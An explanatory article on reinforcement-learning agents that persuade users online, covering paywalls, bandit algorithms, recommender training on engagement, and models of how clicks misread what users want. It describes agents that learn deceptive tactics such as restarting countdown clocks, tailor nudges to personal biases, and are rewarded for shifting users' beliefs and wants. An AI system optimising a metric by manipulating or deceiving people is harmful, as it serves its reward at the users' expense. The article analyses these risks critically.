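# Reinforcement-learning agents that persuade users online: how they work, when they manipulate, and what has been proposed

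## Software agents whose reward depends on what users do

An intelligent software agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal and learns from the results. Such agents run much of the commercial web. They order the videos on a home page, pick the advertisement beside an article, time a shopping app's notifications and set the discount in a promotional email. In each case, the agent succeeds only if a person clicks, stays, buys or comes back. It therefore gains from influencing that person, whether or not the person benefits.

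### A subscription site as an example

A news site that sells subscriptions might use software to decide, each time a visitor opens an article, whether to let them read on or ask them to pay and, if it asks, which offer to show and how to word it. The terms for describing such software come from reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

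The *state* is the information the agent has about the situation, for example that this visitor has read six articles this week, on a phone, mostly in the evening, and let a trial lapse last year. The *action* is what the agent does next, such as showing a four-week trial under a particular headline or waiting until the next article. The *reward* is the number that training pushes up, perhaps 1 for every contract signed or the money each contract brings in. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A policy can be fixed ("show the annual offer after five articles"), but a learning agent revises its policy as rewards arrive. The words "goal" and "choose" refer only to this process, which doesn't require the agent to want to sell anything.

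The Financial Times has run a paywall of roughly this design since January 2025. In an interview that month for Digiday's *Media Briefing*, Fiona Spooner, who heads the paper's consumer revenue business, said the system uses about 50 data points per user, including location, industry, job seniority, and how recently and how often the person has visited. It sets how many free articles a reader gets and which offer then appears. Under the old paywall, which used rules written by staff, many prospective customers saw identical offers. Offers now range from a £4.99-a-month app to a £50-a-month premium tier, according to Digiday's *The Financial Times’ AI paywall drove conversions up 290%*. The wording also varies, Spooner told Tobitt (2025) in *FT says AI-personalised paywall messaging has quadrupled conversion rate*, and the paper is extending the method to readers who are thinking of cancelling.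 None of these accounts names the learning algorithm, so the paywall illustrates the setting and not a particular technique.

More is public about a messaging system built by the company Aampe. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026), written by three Aampe employees, describes an 11-month trial on about 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app. The state covers demographics, past interactions and use of the app. In each action, the agent assembles a message from ready-made parts and chooses a sending time and a channel (push notification, email or text). The reward combines app opens, signs of interest and conversions such as purchases, with a correction for what users would have done anyway. Agents handled 90% of the users, and the other 10% got the company's usual messages.

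For the first four months, marketers kept supplying and refining the message parts. Users in the agents' group opened the app from a notification on 65.3% more days than the comparison group, but had only 0.3% more days with a conversion (an order). Over the next seven months, the agents worked without marketers, using a fixed library of message parts. The differences fell to 57% and 0.2%, and the second was too small to distinguish from zero.

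### What the agent maximises

The textbook account of how such an agent should choose is the rule of expected utility:

a* = argmax over a of Σ P(s′ | a, s) U(a, s′)

Here s is the present state, in which the visitor has read six articles, and a is one of the actions open to the agent. A state that may follow, such as "signs up" or "closes the page", is written s′. P(s′ | a, s) is the probability the agent assigns to s′ following if it takes action a in state s. U(a, s′) is the value of that outcome to the agent, not to the visitor. The sum Σ multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, and argmax selects the action with the highest total, a*.

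Some invented figures illustrate the rule. Suppose the visitor would accept an annual plan with probability 2% and a cheap trial with probability 5%. An annual plan brings the site £200, a trial brings £60 on average, and a closed page brings nothing. The expected value is then £4 for the annual offer and £3 for the trial, so the agent shows the annual offer. If the owner counts sign-ups instead of money, the expected values become 0.02 and 0.05, and the agent shows the trial. The agent's decision changes only because the owner chose a different U, since the visitor and the agent's beliefs are the same in both cases.

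The Financial Times set its paywall to favour lifetime value, the total revenue it expects from a subscriber. By January 2025 lifetime value was up 6% and the share of readers who subscribed was down 10%, which Spooner presented as the intended trade of volume for value. After nearly a year, however, the newspaper reported 290% more conversions among the readers who saw the system. The system covers only the 30 to 40% of the audience who consented to tracking, and Graham MacFadyen, the newspaper's consumer marketing director, suspects that these readers were more likely to subscribe anyway. Engineers at Pinterest tested several different rewards for the agent that tunes their advertisement ranking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) reports that a reward based purely on revenue reduced user satisfaction.

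Deployed agents seldom work through the sum outcome by outcome. Many estimate the expected reward of each action directly from past trials. Bandit algorithms, the simplest kind, count only the immediate reward of each choice. When later rewards count too, the designer sets how much they count with the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 usually written γ. A reward one month away is multiplied by γ, a reward two months away by γ², and so on. A subscriber who pays £10 now and every month from now on is then worth 10/(1 − γ) pounds, which is £100 if γ is 0.9 and £20 if γ is 0.5. Given a choice between that subscriber and a single £30 sale today, an agent with a γ of 0.9 would choose the subscriber, and one with a γ of 0.5 would choose the sale.

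Much of the research is about *recommender systems*, which select and order the items a user sees. Their reward is usually some form of *engagement*, meaning measured activity such as clicks, likes, watch time, replies and return visits. For example, the Chinese shopping site Taobao suggests search queries on its homepage. Its developers update the suggestion policy every day by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the share of suggestions that users click. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that the daily updates raised this share in a ten-day test.

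### Two parties, each with a utility

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, apply the expected-utility rule to the user as well as the agent. The visitor to the news site also has actions to choose from (subscribe, close the page, read something else), beliefs about what will follow from each, and a utility, which might be staying informed without spending much. The agent's utility depends on the user's action. The agent presents something, the user responds, and the response both determines the agent's reward and gives it information about the user. Then the cycle repeats. The two in effect cooperate where their utilities align and compete to the extent that their utilities diverge. The agent cannot observe the user's utility and has to infer it from behaviour.

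Neither the agent nor the user can carry out the maximisation in full. Herbert Simon introduced this idea in his 1956 work on bounded rationality, which described decision-makers with limited time, information and computing power. People rely on heuristics, shortcuts that work well in familiar settings but can fail elsewhere. Others can use these shortcuts when they are predictable.

Burr and colleagues distinguish four ways an agent can steer a user, based on which part of the user's decision the agent acts on.

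**Coercion** restricts the actions available to the user. The agent removes an option or attaches a condition to it, as when a viewer cannot skip a promotional video or must hand over personal data to use a service. Taken literally, this definition covers paywalls, since payment is a condition on reading, yet few people would say that a newspaper coerces its readers by charging them. Distinguishing coercion from ordinary terms of sale requires a view of what the user was entitled to in the first place, which the definition does not provide. Burr and colleagues acknowledge hard cases and give the example of a German antitrust case over whether Facebook used its popularity to force users to accept its terms on data collection.

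**Deception** leaves the options alone and falsifies the user's estimate of what they are worth, the user's U. Clickbait is the standard example: the headline promises something that the article does not contain, the agent collects its click, and the reader gets nothing. The reader has reasoned correctly from false premises. (One could equally place the error in P, since the reader is wrong about what will follow the click.)

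The other two kinds are forms of persuasion, which Burr and colleagues define as influence without coercion or deception, in line with B. J. Fogg's 2003 work on persuasive technology.

**Trading** changes the user's real payoffs. The agent offers something worth more to the user than the alternatives and gets its reward when the user accepts. A hotel site trades when it asks whether location or price matters more and sorts its list accordingly. The Financial Times trades when it offers a student rate after a student's trial. The agent benefits the user only as a means to its reward, so it has no reason to give away more than the deal requires. Software can judge how large an offer each customer needs. In a test in May and June 2024, the algorithm described in *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025) sent large discounts to customers who needed a reason to buy and small ones to customers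 who were going to buy anyway. The Financial Times does not vary the price of a given product from reader to reader. The Washington Post has told subscribers that an algorithm set their price using their personal data, according to Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Is Using Reader Data to Set Subscription Prices* (2026), but it has not explained how.

**Nudging** influences the argmax, the step in which the user compares options, without changing the options or their payoffs. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge predictably shifts choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or significantly changing its price. Thaler and Sunstein add that it must be easy and cheap to avoid. A subscription form with the annual plan already ticked is a nudge because many people keep the default.

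A learning agent can also fit the nudge to the person. Burr and colleagues cite online studies by Matz and colleagues (2017), covering 3.5 million people, in which advertisements matched to a person's extraversion or openness to experience drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents* (2024) suggests that a phone holds enough data on its owner's habits to indicate which biases that person is prone to, and that reinforcement learning can then pick the nudge most likely to work.

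On a real page, these kinds of influence can be hard to tell apart. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports an experiment in which the Boston Globe tested six different emails on its digital subscribers in July 2019. Four offered discounts and one offered a $20 gift card, which are trades. The sixth only thanked the subscriber, which changes no payoff and so comes closer to a nudge. Now suppose a news site puts a countdown clock beside an offer. The clock is a nudge if the offer really ends at midnight, but a deception if it restarts for every visitor. An agent rewarded for the number of sign-ups gets the same reward for each sign-up either way, so its training won't favour the honest clock unless the designer makes it do so.

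Despite this indifference, such agents can benefit users a good deal. Nobody can look through a catalogue of a million songs or hotel rooms, and an agent that removes the worst options helps people with limited time choose better. A search engine does its job when the user finds the right link and leaves. Fitness trackers nudge people who want to be nudged. One that Burr and colleagues describe works out when its wearer should start getting ready for bed and sends a reminder of the bedtime the wearer had committed to. They also mention proposals for nudges that slow people down, such as a prompt to think again before sharing an emotional news story. In these cases, the user would endorse the action that earns the agent its reward.

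### When the user changes

In all four kinds of influence, the agent affects what the user does without changing the user's beliefs or wants. Burr and colleagues call these first-order effects. But people also learn from experience, and a long run of interactions may change the user. These second-order effects come in two forms, one for each term of the user's formula.

The first is a change in beliefs, P. A news feed shows readers the articles they are most likely to click on, which are not a representative sample of what people write or think. Readers tend to treat them as one anyway, so their sense of what most people believe may drift. If the drift changes what they click on, the agent adjusts to the new clicks and shows them more of the same, creating a positive feedback loop.

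The second is a change in wants, U, also known as a preference shift. Someone who occasionally finds something delightful on a site learns to come back and check. Pulling down a screen to refresh it only sometimes brings a new notification, and this kind of variable reward also keeps gamblers at a machine. Burr and colleagues place behavioural addiction at the extreme of this kind of change. They treat both changes as side effects, because the agent is rewarded for the immediate click and nobody aimed at the lasting change in the user.

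Burr and colleagues acknowledge that it was unclear, when they wrote, how often any of this happens. On beliefs, they cite Boxell and colleagues (2017), who found that political polarisation in the United States had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet, with larger increases among people over 75 than among those aged 18 to 39. Flaxman and colleagues (2016) examined the browsing histories of 50,000 American news readers and found that articles reached through social media or search engines were associated with more ideological segregation, but also with more exposure to opposing views. The effects were modest. On wants, several reviews had concluded that the evidence did not establish that heavy use of social media amounts to addiction. Burr and colleagues therefore present second-order effects as a possibility that needs study, and they base their case more on the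 mechanism, in which two learners adapt to each other, than on measured harm.

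## How an agent learns which offer or message works

An agent can learn to influence people without a theory of what persuades them. It tries its options on many users, records the results and increasingly chooses the options that have worked. The simplest agents need little more than two counters for each option.

### The learning loop

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes an agent that picks the story to feature on Yahoo's front page. When a visitor arrives, the agent reads the *context*, a list of numbers describing the visitor and the available stories, and chooses a story. It receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. The agent records the result, adjusts how it chooses, and starts again with the next visitor. A bandit algorithm that uses context in this way is a *contextual bandit*.

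The agent sees how people react only to the offers or messages it shows, so it has to try an option to learn how well it works. It must therefore balance *exploitation*, choosing the option with the best record so far, against *exploration*, trying the others in case they are better. Suppose a site tests a plain subscription offer against one with a countdown timer, and the timer would persuade 9% of visitors to sign up. There is a 39% chance that the first ten people to see the timer all leave without signing up. If the plain offer has had even one sign-up by then, an agent that only exploits will drop the timer for good, even if it is the better offer.

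Exploration also loses some reward, because some visitors get the worse option. Researchers measure the total loss as *regret*, the reward the agent could have expected from always making the best choice minus the reward it can expect from the choices it makes. One simple compromise, called ε-greedy, picks an option at random in a small fraction ε of visits and takes the best-looking option in the rest. If ε stays fixed, however, the agent keeps picking at random just as often, even after some options have already failed.

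### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores more selectively. It chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance that the option is the best, given the evidence so far. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) and *Stacked Thompson Bandits* (2017) describe the version for yes-or-no rewards such as sign-ups.

For each option, the agent keeps two numbers, α and β. Together they define a *beta distribution*, a curve over all possible conversion rates from 0 to 1 that is higher where a rate is more plausible. Both numbers start at 1, which makes every rate equally plausible. The mean of the curve is α/(α + β), and the curve narrows as the numbers grow. On each visit, the agent takes three steps:

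1. It draws one random rate from each option's curve.
2. It shows the option with the highest draw.
3. It updates the record of that option only. With r = 1 for a sign-up and r = 0 otherwise, the rule is α ← α + r and β ← β + (1 − r).

The agent explores because an option with few trials has a wide curve, which sometimes produces the highest draw even when its mean is low. As trials accumulate, the curves separate and the weaker option produces the highest draw less often. In a three-option example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), the agent would choose the first option about 82% of the time, the third about 18% and the second practically never.

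To make the method contextual, the agent can keep a separate pair of numbers for each kind of visitor.

### The countdown timer

Suppose the plain offer converts 4% of both first-time and returning visitors, while the countdown timer converts 9% of first-time visitors and 3% of returning ones. Nobody at the site knows these rates. The staff have written the two offers, and the agent keeps four records, one for each combination of offer and visitor type.

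At first, all four curves are flat and the agent chooses at random. Suppose a first-time visitor arrives and the agent draws 0.31 for the plain offer and 0.72 for the timer, so it shows the timer. The visitor leaves. β for that record rises from 1 to 2, and the mean falls from one half to one third. Most visitors leave without signing up, and within a few dozen visits all four means are far below one half. The agent can then begin to distinguish the offers by their sign-ups.

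The table shows the records after 400 visits of each kind, assuming for simplicity that the agent happened to split them evenly between the offers and that sign-ups matched the true rates. The last column gives the probability that the agent will show each offer to the next visitor of that kind.

| Visitor | Offer | Shown | Sign-ups | α, β | Mean | Chance of being next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
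| First-time | Plain | 200 | 8 | 9, 193 | 4.5% | 2% |
| First-time | Timer | 200 | 18 | 19, 183 | 9.4% | 98% |
| Returning | Plain | 200 | 8 | 9, 193 | 4.5% | 70% |
| Returning | Timer | 200 | 6 | 7, 195 | 3.5% | 30% |

The agent has almost settled on the timer for first-time visitors. It takes longer with returning visitors because their sign-up rates, 3% with the timer and 4% with the plain offer, are harder to tell apart. Suppose that, later on, it has shown returning visitors the plain offer 9,000 times, for 360 sign-ups, and the timer 1,000 times, for 30. The timer still wins the draw in about one in fifteen of their visits, and that share keeps shrinking. Eventually, the agent shows the timer almost exclusively to first-time visitors.

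If 40% of visitors are new, this policy converts 6% of all visitors. Showing everyone the plain offer would convert 4%, and showing everyone the timer would convert 5.4%. A bandit without context can only look for the best single offer, so it would end up showing everyone the timer, even though the timer makes returning visitors less likely to convert. If fewer than one visitor in six were new, the same bandit would end up showing everyone the plain offer.

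No one at the site decided to put pressure on newcomers, and the agent's records don't show why the two groups respond differently. Returning visitors may have seen the clock restart, but the four pairs of numbers would be the same whatever the explanation. Burr and colleagues point out that this kind of design process can arrive at a highly effective tactic by chance and then exploit it. The records also end at the sign-up, so a new subscriber who cancels a week later still counts as a success.

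### From two groups to many features

An agent can keep separate records for two kinds of visitor, but not for every possible detailed profile. The Financial Times paywall uses about 50 data points per reader. If each were only a yes-or-no fact, there would be about a quadrillion possible profiles. Almost all of them would have no visitors to learn from, so the agent has to generalise from one visitor to another.

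LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues introduced, does this by giving each feature a weight. It predicts the reward of an option as θ·x, where x is the list of features and θ is the list of weights for that option. In the timer example, x could be (1, 1) for a first-time visitor and (1, 0) for a returning one. The timer's weights would then approach 0.03 and 0.06, which predict 9% for first-time visitors and 3% for returning ones. The plain offer's weights would approach 0.04 and 0, which predict 4% for both. The staff supply "first visit" as one field among many and the agent learns how much it matters, so they don't need to divide visitors into groups.

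To explore, LinUCB adds a bonus for uncertainty and chooses the option with the highest total:

score = θ·x + c √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The matrix A records how often the agent has shown the option to visitors with each combination of features. The bonus is large when similar visitors have rarely seen the option, and it shrinks as more of them see it. The designer sets c, which controls how strongly the agent explores. A starts as the identity matrix and b starts at zero. After each visit, the agent updates both for the chosen option by A ← A + xxᵀ and b ← b + rx, then recomputes the weights as θ = A⁻¹b.

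Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on logs of Yahoo's front page from May 2009 rather than on live visitors. They condensed more than a thousand facts about each user into six numbers, five of which described how closely the user resembled each of five groups of readers. For a random sample of visits, Yahoo had featured a random story and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Li and colleagues went through these visits in order and had the algorithm choose a story for each. If its choice matched the story Yahoo had shown, they counted the result and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise they skipped the visit. On a week of data with about 36 million visits, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit without context. Its advantage was larger when data were scarce.

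This replay method gives an unbiased estimate if Yahoo chose stories at random and the visits were independent. Visits are independent only if the story a reader sees today doesn't affect what they click tomorrow, and a bandit algorithm doesn't account for such effects either.

### Counting later rewards

Full reinforcement learning drops that assumption. An action may change the state that the agent faces next, so the agent values it by all the rewards that follow, with later ones discounted. The *value function* Q(s, a) is the expected total when the agent takes action a in state s and then continues with its policy:

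Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Suppose a visitor to the news site has opened a sixth article. If the agent shows the offer now, the visitor signs up with probability 4% and otherwise never returns. If the agent waits, the visitor comes back for a seventh article with probability 80%, and then signs up with probability 6% when shown the offer. A bandit would show the offer now, because waiting produces no immediate sign-up. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.0432 expected sign-ups, more than the 0.04 from showing the offer now.

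The agent can learn these values without following each visitor to the end. When the visitor returns, the agent looks up its current estimate for the new situation, discounts it, and adds whatever reward came in between. It then moves its old estimate a small step η towards the result:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action. In this way, information about a sign-up travels back, visit by visit, to the earlier actions that led to it.

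*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes SlateQ, a method Google used to apply this rule to YouTube. YouTube's existing ranker scored videos partly by their expected immediate engagement. The developers kept the neural network and its inputs but replaced that score with an estimate of long-term engagement. For each video a user had clicked, the training target was the immediate engagement plus the estimated value of the next set of recommendations. To estimate that value, they weighted each video in the set by its chance of being clicked. They also discounted future value by the time between visits, since a user might return after an hour or a week.

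In a three-week live test on a small share of users, people who received these recommendations had more engagement time per session than the comparison group. The paper gives no overall percentage for the gain in its text. Both groups' rankers had the same inputs and network design, so the gain probably comes from counting later engagement.

### Adjusting the policy directly

A second family of methods doesn't choose actions by comparing their values. A *policy-gradient* method starts with a policy that gives each action a probability, π(a | s), and changes these probabilities in whatever direction raises the expected reward. The oldest version, REINFORCE, uses this formula:

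∇J = E[Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

J is the expected total reward, Rₜ is the discounted reward from step t onwards, and ∇ is the direction of steepest increase. If a session ends in a sign-up, the update makes each action the agent took in that session slightly more likely in the same situation. If the session earns no reward, Rₜ is zero and the probabilities stay the same. Over many sessions, actions that tend to come before rewards become more common.

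The formula assumes that the policy in training also produced the sessions. Running a half-trained policy on customers can be costly, so developers often use logs from an older policy and correct for the difference. They weight each logged action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy showed the timer to 10% of returning visitors and the new one would show it to 50%, each logged timer counts five times. If the old policy never showed the timer to returning visitors, the logs contain no examples of it to reweight.

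For a sequence of actions, the weights multiply. Three actions with a weight of 5 each have a combined weight of 125, so a single unusual session can outweigh a hundred ordinary ones and make training erratic. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender, which Minmin Chen and colleagues described in 2018, avoided this by using only one of the weights instead of their product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that the recommender increased viewing time by 0.85% in live tests.

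*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) kept several factors instead. The team, mainly from the Russian internet company VK, trained a music recommender on a public dataset. The reward was 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track played. Using several factors gave a higher estimated reward than using one, and the agent also beat models that only predict the next track. Both results are estimates from logs and rely partly on a model of how listeners respond. The team hasn't reported a test on real listeners.

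### Rewarding the return visit

The results a business wants from a user often take months to appear. In 2015, Georgios Theocharous and colleagues proposed choosing advertisements by a customer's *lifetime value*. Companies whose apps depend on daily use similarly want users to return, but it is difficult to credit a return visit to any one recommendation.

The Chinese video app Kuaishou used an agent to weight the predictions that determine which videos a user sees. Eight models first predict how the user will react to each candidate video, for example by watching it for a long time, liking it or commenting. The agent then sets a weight between 0 and 4 for each type of prediction, the system adds up the weighted predictions, and the app shows the six videos with the highest totals. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues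 (2023) trained the agent to minimise the time until the user next opens the app.

The time a user takes to return is a noisy and slow reward. People come back at different rates on weekdays and weekends, and some would come back whatever they saw. So Cai and colleagues divided each return time by a prediction of it, which gave the agent credit only for doing better than expected. They trained separate policies for very active and less active users. They also gave the agent some reward for watch time and interactions, because waiting hours or days for each result made learning inefficient.

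In a live test against Kuaishou's usual method for tuning such weights, the agent's advantage grew for about 100 days. By then, users were opening the app 0.45% more often and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. The share of users who returned the next day rose by 0.053%. Cai and colleagues regard even 0.01% as statistically significant at this scale, and Kuaishou has fully rolled out the system.

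### Writing the message

All these agents choose among existing items, but Meta has trained a language model to write new ones. Its Text Generation tool suggests variations on an advertiser's own text, which the advertiser can accept, edit or ignore. Meta trained the first versions to imitate examples of good rewriting. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of training the model on clicks as well.

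Jiang and colleagues began with pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their text. They trained a *reward model* to give the higher score to the text in each pair that had drawn more clicks per view. A language model then wrote new advertisements, the reward model scored them, and a policy-gradient algorithm made high-scoring text more likely. Two penalties kept the language model from drifting too far from its original style and from writing at length. Jiang and colleagues say that advertisers ultimately want purchases, but that they used clicks because purchases are so rare that the signal would have been far noisier.

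A ten-week randomised trial from February to April 2024 compared the resulting model, AdLlama, with the imitation model among 34,849 American advertisers. Those with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view, an increase from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. Given the standard error, the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their text, so they seem to have liked its suggestions. The paper doesn't show whether the additional clicks led to purchases. In the 2026 trial of Aampe's messaging agents, app opens rose sharply but orders barely increased.

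### Predicting later actions

Engineers at Pinterest also wanted to increase return visits, but they considered reinforcement learning hard to run in production. It needs a lot of interaction data, and a reward designed for the home feed may not suit search or notifications. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes their alternative, which relies on ordinary prediction.

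The engineers first looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later use. About 4% of people who had been active at most one day a week went on to use Pinterest at least three days a week. Saving images and following a trail from one image to related ones tended to come before this change. Glancing at many different topics did not, and after controlling for how many images a person had seen, it was associated with less use later.

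The engineers then built these signs into training in three ways:

- When the system recommends an image, one new training label counts the saves, downloads or screenshots that follow in the same session, with later ones discounted.
- Another label marks images that users open and abandon almost at once, and the ranker moves such images down.
- Images that interest a user despite lying outside that user's known interests count double in training.

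For the first two, a model learns to predict both the new label and immediate reactions such as clicks, and the ranking score is a weighted sum of all the predictions. The engineers chose weights that kept immediate engagement steady while improving return visits.

In live tests on the home feed, labels that counted later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly users by 0.1%. The penalty for abandoned images initially used a one-second threshold for everyone, and engagement and return visits fell among less active users. After the engineers lowered the threshold to half a second for that group, total time in the app rose by 0.35%. In notifications, labels for later actions raised weekly users by about 0.11%.

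The link between saving images and coming back is only a correlation, since people who like Pinterest may save more images and also return more often. The live tests are stronger evidence because they compared users who got the new rankings with users who didn't.

### How much of this is reinforcement learning?

None of these companies reports what share of its ranking uses reinforcement learning, but the published descriptions suggest that they rely mostly on supervised prediction. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes the usual design, in which a model learns from past records how likely a user is to click on an item, and the system ranks items by that probability. Google's advertising system combined the predicted probability of a click with the price the advertiser would pay for it (Burr et al., 2018). Matveev et al. (2026)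 write that the models that first narrow down a large catalogue typically learn to predict the user's next item. They also report that some recent systems trained by reinforcement learning, including OneRec and OxygenREC, mainly learn to agree with an existing ranking model and do not optimise long-term reward.

For a single decision, the distinction matters little. A supervised model trained on logs in which both kinds of visitor saw both offers will predict 9% for the timer with first-time visitors. A site that always shows the offer with the highest prediction will show them the timer, just as the bandit did. The main difference is that the supervised model doesn't explore, so it can't learn about combinations that the logs don't contain.

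The distinction matters when one action affects the next. A click predictor does not favour an action that earns nothing now but makes the user more valuable later, such as waiting for the seventh article. Counting later rewards lets an agent favour such actions, but it also gives the agent an incentive to change the user.

The name of an algorithm doesn't show whether it is trained on users' immediate responses or also on what they do later. Meta trained AdLlama by reinforcement learning, but its reward is a click on one advertisement, so it covers only the immediate response, as a bandit's does. Pinterest's models make supervised predictions, but some of their labels include what users do for the rest of the session. If a company keeps retraining such a model on the behaviour of users whom the last version steered, the process comes close to *policy iteration*, the standard reinforcement-learning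 cycle of estimating how well a policy does and then improving it. SlateQ's developers described their own retraining this way.

How far into the future the training target reaches matters more. A click predictor's target ends with the click, and Pinterest's labels for later actions end with the session. Kuaishou's agent multiplies the weight by 0.95 for each further session, so a return visit twenty sessions from now has about 36% of the weight of the next one.

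## What clicks and sign-ups fail to measure

The agent that learned to show first-time visitors a countdown timer was rewarded for sign-ups. Suppose the news site now follows its new subscribers for six months. Among first-time visitors, two thirds of those who signed up under the timer cancel, compared with one tenth of those who took the plain offer. The timer still persuades 9% of first-time visitors to sign up, but only 3% stay subscribed. The plain offer persuades 4%, and 3.6% stay subscribed. An agent that received a reward of 1 for each subscriber who stayed would therefore show first-time visitors the plain offer.

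If returning visitors who take the plain offer also cancel one time in ten, and 40% of visitors are newcomers, the agent's policy signs up 6% of all visitors and keeps 3.36%. Showing everyone the plain offer signs up 4% and keeps 3.6%. The agent's policy therefore raises its reward by half but leaves the site with about 7% fewer lasting contracts.

If the site counts kept contracts, it has to wait six months for each result. Also, 3% is much harder to tell from 3.6% than 4% is from 9%, so the agent needs about 37 times as many visitors to be equally sure of the difference. Meta faced a similar choice when it trained its advertising model on clicks because purchases were too rare.

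Whether visitors keep a subscription also doesn't reliably show what they want. They may cancel because they only wanted a month's access, or stay because they forgot they were subscribed. A longer record of their behaviour is usually a better guide to what they want, but the agent still has to infer this from their actions.

### The same click from different wants

Such rewards assume that people's choices show what they want, an idea that economists call *revealed preference* and that Paul Samuelson set out in 1938. Burr and colleagues explain that designers of online agents rely on it because asking users what they want costs money and interrupts them, while clicks are recorded as people use the service. But the agent then learns what makes people click without learning why.

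Suppose two readers open every celebrity story they see. One enjoys the stories and would happily read more, while the other wishes the site would stop showing them. If the two have the same features and click history, the agent's estimates for them are identical. More clicks won't help distinguish them, because they would only make the estimate of the readers' shared click rate more precise.

A click records only what a person wanted at that moment. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) distinguishes such preferences from *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A person can like a film and be glad to like it, or like it and wish they didn't. Someone may also dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. Meta-preferences tend to be more stable. For example, walking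 past a fast-food restaurant can change what a person wants to eat now without changing their wish to be healthy.

Some evidence suggests that people spend a good deal of their time online on guilty pleasures. Burr and colleagues cite 2017 figures collected by the campaign Time Well Spent and the screen-time app Moment. People spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook, and 64% of users regretted their use of it. People who install a screen-time app may worry more than most about their habits, so the 64% figure may not hold for Facebook users in general.

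Asking people what they want doesn't fully solve the problem either. Ashton and Franklin note that people may misreport their preferences and that the wording of a question affects the answer. Burr and colleagues add that, according to some psychologists, people often have no settled preference and construct one when they have to choose. In those cases, the agent has no fact to discover about what the user "really" wants.

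### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this conflict mathematically. The model leaves out profit and assumes that the platform aims only to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading what users do.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who looks at one item after another. An impulsive self reacts first. If an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next item. This happens with probability *p*, which the researchers call the *moreishness* of the content. Otherwise, a reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while it is interested, and after each item its interest continues with probability *q*. Viewing each item also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Kleinberg and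 colleagues count only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's welfare.

A session has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, the user looks at 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user stays only as long as items keep hooking the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each at a loss of W. Adding the two parts gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

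expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away.

The table uses invented values, with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8. Only the moreishness changes from row to row.

| Moreishness, p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
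| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 5/7 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Each step down to the fourth row leaves the user worse off, but a platform that sees only session length would regard it as an improvement. At the next step the user quits "cold turkey", and nothing in the platform's data shows beforehand that this will happen. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any starting values under which the user would visit. If a platform can change only the moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero benefit.

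Longer sessions can also come from better content. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 4/5 to 6/7, the items hold the reflective self's interest for longer. Sessions again average seven items, but the benefit is 3.5 instead of 0.5. The platform cannot use session length to distinguish the two cases.

Moreish content is often also more valuable. Suppose v rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 that p rises. The benefit then climbs from 2.5 to a peak of 3.5 at p = 0.5, where sessions average six items. Up to that point, engagement is a good guide to welfare. A platform that maximises session length will keep raising p to about 0.86, where sessions average eleven items and the benefit has fallen to zero.

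Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the content with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best content available, then it is either more moreish or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Because of the second possibility, a platform that judges content by session length can choose worse content even when users have no impulsive self. For example, a short repair video with a value of 3 leaves the viewer 2 better off. A series of five videos with a value of 1.2 each leaves the viewer only 1 better off, but produces five times the engagement.

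A platform could check for moreishness by asking users how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. In the model, as sessions get longer, the average benefit eventually falls if p is greater than q and rises if q is greater than p. Satisfaction that first rises and then falls would suggest content that is valuable but hard to stop using.

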